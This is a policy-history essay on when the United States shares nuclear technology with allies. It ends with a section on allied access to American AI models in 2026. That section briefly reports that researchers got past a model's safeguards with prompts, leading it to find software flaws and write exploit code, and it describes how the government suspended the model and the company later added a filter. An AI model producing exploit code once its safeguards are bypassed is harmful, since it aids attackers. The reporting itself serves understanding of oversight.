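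The available records do not show how much negative guidance the French received. The archive's summary, reposted in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 26. maj 2011* (2011), says the method was controversial within the government and that it is unclear when it became available. The Pentagon slowed the whole program in March 1974 after a quarrel with France over energy policy, despite Nixon's assurance about a political price. When cooperation resumed in 1975, Kissinger wanted to "dribble this out" to keep his leverage, according to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*. That August the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, complained of slow progress and asked for negative guidance on submarines and multiple-warhead missiles. He mentioned the technique in his memoirs, so the French probably received some. French records remain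 closed, but Burr told Space Daily that the French "kept asking for more", which suggests they found it useful.

In September 1975, Kissinger ruled on a Pentagon plan to expose samples of French re-entry vehicle material to an American nuclear test in Nevada without telling the French. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, warned him that the French needed only a "simple confirmation" that the material was acceptable, which an enthusiastic official might easily let slip. Kissinger approved the exposure on condition that nobody passed on the results. He rejected a proposal to let France buy an advanced American computer for weapon design.

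Ullman argued that the program had "almost certainly" broken American law. The White House replied in 1989 that the cooperation had been entirely consistent with the Atomic Energy Act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. The government's case is reasonable for missiles, since the 1961 agreement covered the operation of delivery systems and much of the technology was unclassified, but it is weaker for warheads. In 1973 Kissinger had assured Galley that criticizing the French program did not require the approval of Congress. Two years later, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, he told President Ford that helping with nuclear weapon design would require it. Advice on a trigger would therefore have required approval, unless telling a designer that an idea is wrong does not count as help.

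Ullman accepted that the US exchanges with France, unlike those with Britain, had mostly avoided weapon design. Tertrais adds that, as far as anyone outside government knows, the United States never gave France a warhead design. In 1985 the two governments amended the 1961 agreement to cover the safety, security and reliability of nuclear activities, which gave that part of the cooperation a firmer legal basis.

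France stayed outside NATO's military command throughout the 1970s, so the 1964 condition about assigning forces to the alliance was a policy that a president could drop. But the law still required going to Congress for warhead designs, which limited what France received.

### Canada's submarines and the American veto

In June 1987 Canada announced that it would buy ten to twelve nuclear-powered attack submarines for about $8 billion. It wanted them to counter Soviet submarines, patrol under the Arctic ice, and assert Canada's claim to the Northwest Passage, the sea route through its Arctic islands. The United States rejected that claim and sent its own submarines through without asking permission. The Canadian policy paper cited both Soviet and American submarines as threats to Canada's sovereignty, according to Science for Peace's *Nuclear Attack Submarines For Canada?*.

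The US Navy quickly ruled out selling American designs, which left the French Rubis class and the British Trafalgar class (Brubaker 1990, *Taking a Dive for a Friend*). Gerald Brubaker took part in the decision and the negotiations for the office of the US secretary of defense.

Britain could not sell Canada the Trafalgar without American consent. The submarine's reactor descended from the Westinghouse plant that Britain had bought under the 1958 agreement, which restricts onward transfer of American technology. British negotiators argued that the technology had changed greatly in 30 years and openly resented the continuing controls, but they still had to get the agreement amended. The United States and Canada also had to renegotiate their 1959 agreement. In Hansard (1987), a British minister says the Americans had agreed to release enough information for Canada to make a decision, but that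 any transfer of equipment or material would need changes to American legislation.

The US Navy had strong reasons to use that veto. It did not want Canadian submarines tracking its own in disputed waters, and it valued knowing that any unidentified submarine under the Arctic ice must be Soviet. Rickover's old organization, Naval Reactors, feared that an accident aboard a Canadian submarine would turn the public against all nuclear ships and close ports to the 40 percent of US Navy vessels that had reactors. Other Pentagon officials thought that exempting submarine fuel from ordinary safeguards would help Brazil and Argentina justify their own nuclear programs, a concern that later became the main objection to AUKUS. The State Department saw no such danger because Canada had an excellent non-proliferation record.

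In April 1988 President Reagan approved the transfer anyway, after Margaret Thatcher had written to him personally in support of it. His decision stunned his own officials. American negotiators then spent more than six months telling the Canadians in detail what operating a naval reactor would require, from training and licensing to component testing. Canada agreed to the American terms, which were so demanding that few of the negotiators had expected it to accept.

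### Cost or American opposition?

Brian Mulroney's government cancelled the submarines in April 1989. Brubaker concludes that the protectors of American nuclear technology "had prevailed". But the United States had approved the transfer by then, and there are good reasons to think Canada would have dropped the plan even without American resistance.

Critics had shown that the program would need billions of dollars in additional industrial infrastructure. Canada cut the number of boats to five or six, but the cost still seemed prohibitive. By February 1989, 71 percent of Canadians opposed the purchase, and many in the armed forces feared for the rest of their budget. The Cold War was also easing, and the Library of Parliament (1988) had warned that there might be little public support for a large increase in defense spending. Canada even lost interest in the cheaper Rubis, which it could have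 bought without the risk of an American veto.

American officials probably still made cancellation more likely. Their demands revealed costs that Canada had overlooked, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had set tough conditions for approving a revised agreement. Brubaker, whose department had opposed the sale and could have claimed credit for stopping it, says he does not know how much the negotiations influenced Canada's decision.

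| | Canada in 1987–89 | Australia from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | NPT member without nuclear weapons | NPT member without nuclear weapons |
| Relationship | Close military and intelligence ally | Close military and intelligence ally |
| Where the boats would operate | Partly in waters whose status the United States disputed | Alongside American submarines based in Western Australia |
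| What the US Navy would sell | Nothing directly | Its own Virginia-class submarines |
| Technology for the buyer | Construction under license in Canada, with reactor cores from Britain | Complete submarines, then local construction around sealed reactors |
| Main rival | A Soviet Union improving its relations with the West | A China expanding its navy |

Reagan was willing to let Britain sell submarines to Canada because of Canada's good record on non-proliferation, but the US Navy still would not sell Canada its own. Australia had a similar record. It also wanted to operate its submarines in waters where the United States welcomed more of them, while Canada planned to use some of its submarines to watch the Americans.

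## Which conditions explain the decisions to share

Six conditions might explain why the United States shared nuclear technology with some allies and refused it to others. All of them are loose enough to fit almost any case in hindsight, so each needs an exact definition:

1. Capability: the ally has already built a working example of what it wants, or would probably do so within three years without help.
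2. Return: the ally offers something the supplier wants, such as technical data, raw material, money or a base.
3. Shared threat: both governments plan their defense against the same adversary and would use the technology against it.
4. Secrecy: the officials who must approve the transfer believe the ally can protect what it receives.
5. Control: the supplier keeps a veto over how the ally uses the technology or whether it passes it on.
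6. Permission: the supplier's law allows the transfer, or its legislature is willing to change the law.

The table's France column covers the warhead designs that France lacked in 1958, and its Canada column covers President Reagan's approval of the submarine transfer.

| | Britain, 1946 | Britain, 1958 | NATO hosts, from 1957 | France, 1958 | Canada, 1988 | Australia, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
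| Outcome | Cut off | Warhead designs and a reactor | Bombs in American custody | No designs | Approved, but Canada cancelled | Sealed reactors |
| Capability | No | Yes | No | Fission bomb only | No | No |
| Return | Uranium ore | Designs and bases | Bases, aircraft and crews | Little | Little | Money and a base |
| Shared threat | Emerging | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Secrecy | In doubt | Yes, despite past spies | Little to protect | In doubt | Yes | Yes |
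| Control | On paper | Onward transfer | Use | None agreed | Onward transfer | Onward transfer and copying |
| Permission | No | Yes, after a change in the law | Yes, with American custody | No | Unsettled | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable. Britain in 1946 was six years from its first bomb, so a cutoff of seven years instead of three would change its capability entry from "no" to "yes". France in 1958 was less than two years from a fission bomb but ten years from a hydrogen bomb. American control over Britain in 1946 existed only on paper because it came from the Quebec Agreement, which the senators who wrote the McMahon Act had never seen.

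### What had just changed

Since 1958 the Atomic Energy Act has allowed the president to share military reactors with an ally that has no nuclear weapons, but Australia didn't sign its first agreement on this technology until 2021. The legal permission can't explain that timing because it had existed for decades, so some other condition must have changed.

American nuclear sharing with Britain had broken down by 1946 because Britain had less to offer. The Americans had needed British scientists to finish the bomb quickly, and they stopped sharing information when the war ended. The Canadian spy scandal came afterwards and made Congress stricter.

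Two conditions changed in the autumn of 1957. Sputnik increased the shared threat, and five weeks later a successful hydrogen bomb test showed Britain's capability. Eisenhower promised to seek a new law on October 25, after Sputnik but before the test. NATO's decision in December to stock American weapons in Europe did not depend on capability.

For France, the American reversal around 1970 is more informative than the refusal in 1958. France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968, Nixon took office in January 1969 and de Gaulle resigned in April. The United States began helping France with missiles soon afterwards. Because the three changes came within nine months, it is hard to say which mattered most. Nixon's belief that Washington could not stop the French program is some evidence that France's capability mattered.

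None of the six conditions clearly changed before Reagan approved the Canadian transfer. Canada had asked a year earlier, and Margaret Thatcher had written to Reagan in support.

Australia also made a request before AUKUS. It had a contract to buy diesel submarines from France, which it abandoned in September 2021 when it announced the new partnership. The shared threat had become more serious because China's navy had been growing for years. But that threat alone would not have produced a reactor agreement if Australia had been content with diesel boats. The six conditions describe whether a supplier will agree to a request and leave out whether an ally makes one. Allies that expect a refusal probably don't ask, which would make the United States look more willing to share in the historical record than it was.

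### One condition at a time

A condition is necessary if no transfer happens without it, and sufficient if a transfer always happens with it. One clear exception refutes either claim.

An ally needs existing capability to receive warhead designs, but not to receive other technology. Britain, the only ally known to have received American warhead designs, could already build a hydrogen bomb. But Congress had written that requirement into the law, so the pattern mostly shows that officials followed the law. Capability isn't sufficient, since France apparently received no American design even after it had tested a hydrogen bomb. For other technology, Australia was promised naval reactors although it had never built one, and none of the NATO countries that hosted American bombs had built their own.

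What an ally could offer in return probably mattered less than it appears to, because nearly every ally has something to offer. Canada is an exception, since the US Navy expected to lose more than it gained from Canadian submarines in the Arctic. Britain's share of the uranium ore in 1946 was perhaps the most valuable thing any ally has had to offer, but it did not prevent the cutoff. The Americans were already receiving half of the new ore without giving information in exchange.

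The allies faced a shared threat in every transfer, though only partly in Canada's case. They also faced one when France was refused technology. A shared threat explains the timing of decisions, as in 1957, better than it explains why one ally received more than another.

The United States seems to have been inconsistent about secrecy. It shared designs with Britain despite the spies Fuchs and Maclean, but kept worrying about France. Officials may have found it easier to trust an ally they already wanted to help. When they had doubts, they usually limited what they shared, as they did with France.

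Almost every agreement contains a clause controlling onward transfer, so these clauses do not distinguish one case from another. They also place little burden on the recipient. A veto over use is much rarer. The United States kept one over the nuclear bombs it stationed in Europe, but not over Britain's warheads or Australia's submarines.

Legal permission is partly the same thing as the decision to share. Congress made the 1946 decision by passing the Act, so explaining the cutoff by the law would be circular. In other cases presidents treated the law as something they could change or work around. Eisenhower got new legislation within nine months of promising it, and Nixon's officials planned to give France advice on warheads that may have been illegal. Permission is also not sufficient, since the law had allowed such sharing for 63 years before AUKUS.

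### Capability or control

No single condition explains all six decisions, but the recipient's capability and American control over the technology together come close. Britain in 1958 could already build a hydrogen bomb, and the United States let it use American designs largely as it liked. The NATO hosts and Australia could not build what they received, so the United States kept custody of the bombs in Europe and required Australia to accept sealed reactors and a ban on making fuel. France in 1958 had no hydrogen bomb, and de Gaulle would not accept American control. Britain in 1946 wanted plant designs that it could not yet produce itself, and it could have copied them freely once it had them.

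The common factor is how much the transfer adds to what the ally can do on its own. It adds little if the ally has nearly developed the technology itself, can't copy what it receives or, in the case of a bomb, can't use it alone.

Some cases fit this explanation badly. The uranium that the United States sold France in 1959 helped France start a reactor industry outside American control. Canada would have learned much more from building its submarines under license than Australia is meant to learn under AUKUS. The sale of Polaris in 1963 is a more serious problem, because Britain had given up on building its own missile and the United States kept no veto over firing the ones it sold. One could answer that Britain already had a nuclear bomber force and would depend on American maintenance, but that stretches the explanation to cover the case.

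### Kroenig's study of sensitive assistance

Statistical studies try to avoid hand-picking cases by counting every transfer that meets a definition. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, published two such studies in 2009. *Exporting the Bomb* examines why states help others towards nuclear weapons. Its companion article, *Importing the Bomb*, examines whether the recipients then become more likely to build them.

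Kroenig counted three kinds of help as "sensitive nuclear assistance": help with designing or building a weapon, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, and help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants. He excluded missiles, bombers, research reactors and power reactors, and required at least two sources for each case. His list has 12 recipients, from China in 1958 to Libya and North Korea in 1997. France supplied five of them, China and Pakistan three each, the Soviet Union, Italy and West Germany one each, and the United States none.

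The first study, which used data from 1951 to 2000, had three main findings, summarized in Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008):

- A state is less likely to help a country when it is much more powerful than that country.
- It is more likely to help a country that shares an enemy with it.
- It is less likely to help anyone if it is vulnerable to pressure from a superpower.

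Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also supplied less, while economic motives appeared to matter little.

In *Exporting the Bomb*, a talk adapted for the Cato Institute, Kroenig (2010) defines a powerful state as one that could invade the recipient. He reasons that such a state loses that option, and the threat of it, once the recipient has a bomb. A state that could not have invaded anyway loses nothing, and may gain if the bomb restrains a stronger rival. France could help Israel in the 1960s because an Israeli bomb would constrain Egypt, which was supporting the rebels that France was fighting in Algeria. The United States can send forces almost anywhere, so it has something to lose from nearly every new nuclear power.

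For the second study, Kroenig used a Cox proportional-hazards model, which estimates how much a factor multiplies the chance that a country without nuclear weapons acquires them in a given year. The data covered 156 countries and 5,901 country-years. The coefficient for sensitive assistance was 2.093, which means that assistance multiplied the chance by about 8.1 (*e*^2.093). The standard error of 0.641 implies a 95 percent range from roughly 2 to 28 times, so the estimated effect is large but very imprecise. Industrial capacity had a much stronger effect, multiplying the chance by about 31.

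Countries that receive help might differ from others in ways that make them more likely to build a bomb. Kroenig therefore matched recipients with similar countries that had received none, and the estimated multiplier rose to nearly 13. When the analysis covered only the 18 countries with a weapons program, the multiplier was 4.4.

### Why Britain is missing from the list

Kroenig's definition of sensitive assistance requires the recipient to be a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it excludes the 1958 exchange with Britain, which had tested its first bomb in 1952, and American help to France in the 1970s. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a review of Kroenig's later book, points out that the definition leaves out Britain's part in the Manhattan Project, although the United States had essentially accepted that it would lead to a British bomb (Wellerstein (2012)). The NATO bombs don't qualify because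 they stay in American custody. The data therefore can't be used to test directly why the United States shared with its allies.

AUKUS is harder to classify. A Virginia-class submarine contains far more weapons-grade uranium than a first bomb would need, and Australia is a non-nuclear-weapon state. But the uranium comes inside a reactor, and the study excludes both power reactors and fuel services. A researcher extending the data would have to decide whether to count Australia as a recipient. If Australia counted, the United States would appear as a supplier for the first time, and it would be supplying a much weaker country, which should rarely happen under the theory.

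Kroenig's reasoning is more useful here than his data. If the United States objects to new nuclear powers because they limit its freedom of action, improving British warheads in 1958 would have reduced that freedom only slightly, since Britain was already a nuclear power. Sealing Australia's reactors also keeps the reduction small. This supports the idea that the United States shares technology when an ally is already capable or when the United States can keep control.

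The theory explains American policy toward France less well. American troops were never likely to invade France, so a French bomb should have limited the United States' freedom of action only a little. Yet Johnson made opposition to the French force formal policy. American officials worried about other things, including French independence within NATO and the example France might set for West Germany.

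### Doubts about the numbers

Only three countries in Kroenig's data, China, Israel and Pakistan, received sensitive assistance and then acquired the bomb by 2000. Removing any one of them left the result intact, but removing any two made it statistically insignificant, as Kroenig acknowledged in a note. The thousands of country-years in the data therefore give less information than a reader might expect, because in most of them a country without the bomb did not acquire one.

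In *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, Derick Bowen, Abdul Tariq and Anna Weisfeiler reanalyzed the data and reported that the effect disappears when the model includes broader measures of a state's own capabilities, such as a standard index that combines population, industry and military strength. Strong states may both attract help and build bombs, and Kroenig's measures of wealth and industrial capacity may not have captured that strength fully. This criticism applies to the findings on the effects of assistance, not to those on suppliers' motives.

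Wellerstein's objection concerns motives. He finds the theory convincing for France and Israel, where historians can read the archives. He is less convinced by it for Pakistan, where the nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold technology abroad. A payment that is trivial for a state may be very tempting to an individual, and treating Pakistan as a single actor misses this. The same problem arises in the American cases. In 1988 the White House, the State Department and the Navy wanted different things, which a table with one column for Canada doesn't show.

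The data may also omit some secret transfers. Kroenig assumed that few were missing because such transfers generally become known within a few years. The American program with France would not have met his definition, but it shows that two democracies could hide nuclear help for nearly two decades.

### Civilian cooperation and the wish to limit the bomb

Matthew Fuhrmann, another political scientist, studied the far more common trade in civilian nuclear technology, using data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Like Kroenig, he saw suppliers' motives as mainly strategic. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, he argued that suppliers use this trade to strengthen their allies, to build ties with the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies.

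Fuhrmann studied so many agreements that he could compare allies with non-allies. The table doesn't allow that comparison because every country in it is an ally. His result suggests that alliance and a common enemy matter more generally, even though they can't explain why Britain and France were treated differently. They may determine which countries are seriously considered, while other conditions determine what each one receives.

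The two scholars disagree about the consequences of sharing. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* found that even training scientists or supplying research reactors makes the spread of nuclear weapons more likely. Kroenig's estimate associated foreign help with building a reactor with a lower likelihood of spread, and in some versions of his test the difference was statistically significant. Their measures differ, since Fuhrmann used cooperation agreements and Kroenig recorded whether a country had ever received help with a reactor. For AUKUS, the evidence is therefore unsettled on whether reactor technology alone encourages a country to build a bomb.

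The historian Francis Gavin starts from American policy rather than a set of transfers. In "Strategies of Inhibition" (2015), he argued that the United States has tried since 1945 to keep nuclear weapons from its friends as well as its enemies, and that this aim ranks with containing the Soviet Union. Washington pursued it through treaties, security guarantees, sanctions and sometimes threats of force. On this view, refusal is the normal policy, and sharing needs a special reason. NATO nuclear sharing fits this view well because it gave West Germany a reason not to acquire its own bomb.

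Sorg tested a related idea in a dissertation on why the United States has stationed nuclear weapons abroad. The evidence largely supported the hypothesis that Washington used the weapons to reassure allies and maintain its sphere of influence. It also supported the hypothesis that they helped project American power, but not that Washington placed them where they were most needed to deter attacks on allies. These findings are consistent with the view that host governments seem to want a visible commitment.

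The 1958 agreement and Nixon's help to France are harder to explain with Gavin's argument. The agreement improved Britain's arsenal and made it easier to keep. But both countries already had the bomb, and a government that has failed to stop an ally from building an arsenal may prefer to have some influence over it, which is close to what Nixon said.

Gavin also distrusts the statistical approach. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-21* (2020), he thinks young scholars are rewarded for quantitative work and discouraged from asking basic questions about history and strategy. Both reviewers in the roundtable agreed. Archives can show what Eisenhower knew on October 25, 1957, which no data set of country-years can. But historians who use archives can still choose cases that suit their argument, and some relevant archives, including French ones, are still closed.

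### How much six cases can prove

Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and six decisions can cover at most six of those combinations. Nobody has observed, for example, how the United States would treat a capable ally with a good security record and no common enemy.

With only six cases, a rule can also fit by chance. If the conditions in the table were filled in by coin toss, and we tested each condition alone and every pair joined by "and" or "or", an average of about 0.4 of the 36 rules would match all four approvals and both refusals. That figure would be higher if we allowed a few debatable entries, as the pairing of capability and control does. The documents on what officials were thinking are stronger evidence for this explanation than its fit with the table.

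The sample is also biased toward famous cases, because historians have written much more about dramatic agreements and quarrels between presidents than about routine requests that an official turned down in a letter. A fair sample would include those requests, along with allies that considered asking but did not. The six decisions also affected one another. Congress wrote the 1958 law, which has governed every later American transfer, partly in reaction to the 1946 law. Because of what it had bought in 1958, Britain could not freely sell Canada a reactor. The United States was the supplier or held the veto in all six cases, so the table can't show whether another country would decide the same way.

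A few famous cases can still refute a general claim. Australia shows that an ally need not already have the technology to get help, and France shows that a common enemy doesn't guarantee help. The cases can also show how a decision came about, including the order of events, but not how much each condition matters or how likely the next ally is to get help.

### South Korea as a test

South Korea's two requests make a better comparison than Britain and France because they came from the same country. The first Trump administration reportedly refused to supply submarine fuel in 2020, but Trump approved the submarine project in 2025. The president, the law and the North Korean threat were the same both times. By 2025, however, AUKUS had set a precedent, and South Korea was offering a large investment and help in tracking Chinese submarines. This suggests that a shared threat and what South Korea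 offered in return influenced the decision, though Trump also had different advisers in his second term.

Capability has become less of an obstacle for the submarine itself. According to The Korea Times' *Arms review committee approves plan for nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026), the South Korean government plans to procure small modular reactors directly for the submarine and has American consent to use uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. Permission is less certain because South Korea still needs a military nuclear agreement, and officials and experts told Bahk that legal requirements and closer scrutiny in Congress could complicate the negotiations.

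Eliot Kang, a former American assistant secretary of state, warned in June 2026 that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the submarine negotiations (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). His warning is about whether the ally might want a bomb of its own, a worry that hardly arose with Canada or Australia. None of the six conditions covers this worry. The secrecy condition concerns only whether an ally will protect what it receives.

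If capability and control are alternatives, we would expect the United States to insist on substantial control over South Korea's fuel, for example by supplying it in sealed units or by limiting enrichment and reprocessing. If it instead supplies fuel that South Korea handles itself and lets the country enrich uranium, the explanation will have failed its first test on a case chosen before the outcome was known.

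## Access that can be withdrawn: allies and American AI models

Suppliers can immediately cut off most of the access that allies have to American AI models. In June 2026 the US government cut off every foreign user of two models, including users in Britain and Australia, and reversed its decision 18 days later.

News reports often treat testing a model and using it as the same thing, although they give an ally very different abilities. An ally may receive at least four things:

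| Kind of access | What the recipient can do | What it keeps after a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Use the public version, within its safeguards | Answers and code it has already received |
| Safety testing | Probe a model, often before release, to judge its dangers | Test results and methods |
| Cyber defense | Search its own software for flaws with a less restricted model | The flaws it found and the repairs |
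| Model weights | Run the model on its own computers | The model itself |

A supplier can withdraw everything in the table except the weights. Testers may see a more dangerous model than the public does. On May 5, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let the companies give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

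### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced what the law firm Steptoe called the first export controls on model weights. They applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The rule did not cover open models or closed models weaker than the best open one.

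A company would have needed a license to send controlled weights to any country, and officials would normally have refused it. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary from the law firm Wiley, lists 18 foreign destinations for which they would normally have granted licenses. Companies based in those places would usually not even have needed a license. The main condition, according to eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, was that they store the weights in a facility that met American security guidelines.

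The list, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), included Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It left out Israel and several NATO members, among them Poland and Turkey, even though Turkey hosts American nuclear bombs.

The rule also covered the weights of some models that foreign companies trained on advanced chips made with American technology. AUKUS similarly gives the United States rights over Australian improvements to its reactor technology. The rule allowed companies to share weights but did not oblige any developer to give them to an allied government.

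The Trump administration dropped the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would burden companies and insult dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Officials told enforcement staff not to enforce it and promised a replacement. The text of the exception was still in the federal code on August 7, 2026, so the department had apparently not finished repealing it.

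Allies on the list lost a published rule that distinguished them from other countries. The loss seemed small at the time, since they could still use American models as customers. When the government next restricted an AI model, it did so in a letter to one company.

### Project Glasswing and the order of June 2

In early April 2026 the American developer Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under this program, Project Glasswing, the organizations searched their own software for flaws before attackers could find them. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

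On June 2 Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It chose organizations whose software would cause catastrophic harm if attackers broke into it, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report that named 14 of the countries. Twelve had been on the 2025 list of exempted allies, and the other two were Switzerland and India. A private company had therefore chosen nearly the same group of trusted countries as the Biden administration, though it had consulted the US government about the expansion.

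The European Union had been negotiating separately for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the two sides agreed in early June on access to Mythos 5, the next version. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes an offer that the EU lost days later. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9 and withdrew it on June 12, so ENISA could have used it for three days at most. It probably never did, because in early July a European Commission spokesman was still hoping to gain access to Mythos.

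President Trump signed an executive order on AI on the same day that Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a voluntary process with three main steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The tests behind this decision are classified.
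2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The order ruled out using this process to create a mandatory licensing system. It did not mention allies. In theory, a Norwegian hospital could become a trusted partner just as an American one could, but American officials would help choose the partners, and the order directed those officials to strengthen American systems.

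### The shutdown and its reversal

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on June 12. The letter ordered it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality, it shut off both models for everyone.

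The 2025 rule was much less strict toward allies. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it would have exempted permanent employees of companies based in the listed countries, which included the United States. The June directive made no exceptions. It also restricted the use of a model, whereas the 2025 rule restricted the movement of its weights. According to HSF Kramer, the directive was the first time the government had used export controls to limit foreign access to a frontier model.

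The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but anyone with the Amazon report could check its claims by running the other models.

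G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the shutdown. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries discussed a way around the ban with Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary. Diplomats told Reuters that selected "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, would get access to the most advanced models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The leaders then had lunch with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the meeting produced nothing conclusive, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

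The government reversed the ban in stages. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for approved organizations, all of them American. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also refused more harmless requests. The company had also promised the US government earlier access to new models and quick warnings about serious bypasses. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

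Ordinary customers abroad could use Fable 5 again on July 1, but foreign cyber defenders had to wait longer for Mythos 5. On June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its international partners in Glasswing, and it gave no date.

A supplier could withdraw an AI model more easily than any other technology in this history. The United States would have to give Australia a year's notice before leaving AUKUS, and an F-35 would keep flying for some time without American support. The partners still knew about the flaws they had found, but could no longer use Mythos 5 to look for new ones.

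### What Britain had, and when

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had unusually early access to Mythos, which makes Britain's position easy to overstate. CEPA, an American think tank, writes that the institute was the only non-American body that could judge the model's safety before its release. Within a week the institute had published an evaluation warning that Mythos could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a few countries, including Britain, could run evaluations at first. The accounts agree that Britain tested Mythos, but CEPA's claim that it was the only foreign tester is doubtful.

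The institute also helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before June 9, as did the US government. Anthropic says the testers spent thousands of hours on this in total.

| | Before June 12, 2026 | June 12 to 30 | From July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Fable 5, from June 9 | None | Fable 5 again |
| Safety testing | Mythos in April, then Fable 5's safeguards | Barred for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Legally possible again |
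| Cyber defense | No confirmed government access | Barred for Mythos 5 | Depended on US approval of foreign partners |
| Model weights | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The cyber defense row is the least certain. The first Glasswing partners were companies and American agencies, and Britain was not among the countries that the Financial Times named in June. But that list was incomplete, and a British company could have joined in either round. The public evidence supports the claim that Britain had access for testing, but not that its government was using Mythos to defend its networks. American agencies were already testing it for cyber defense and espionage, according to Stanciuc.

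Britain got this testing role largely because it had built a useful institute, which gives developers free expert testing in return for access to their models. It created the institute around the time of the AI summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023, and recruited researchers from DeepMind and other leading laboratories. The institute has evaluated more than 30 advanced models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all.

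Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust" and rested on the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But the June directive made no exception for allied testers, including Britain's, even though British officials had just helped examine the safeguards that worried Washington.

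The institute cannot order a company to change or withhold a model. Its access depends on agreements with developers rather than on a treaty like the one that covers British and American warhead research. It has influence because companies and governments find its work useful. In this respect, its position is more like Britain's under the 1958 agreement than the formal terms suggest.

### The unpublished list of trusted partners

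The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July.

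The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning critic of the president, but the sequence of events supports its argument. Ten days after promising not to create a licensing system under the order, the government used a different legal power to take a model off the market, and Lutnick then spoke of approving its return.

Companies can join a "trusted partner" program to use the most advanced models before the public does. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described uncertainty outside the administration about how the program worked. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in mid-October whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally could hardly plan its defenses around such a program, since it could not know whether it qualified or what would disqualify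 it.

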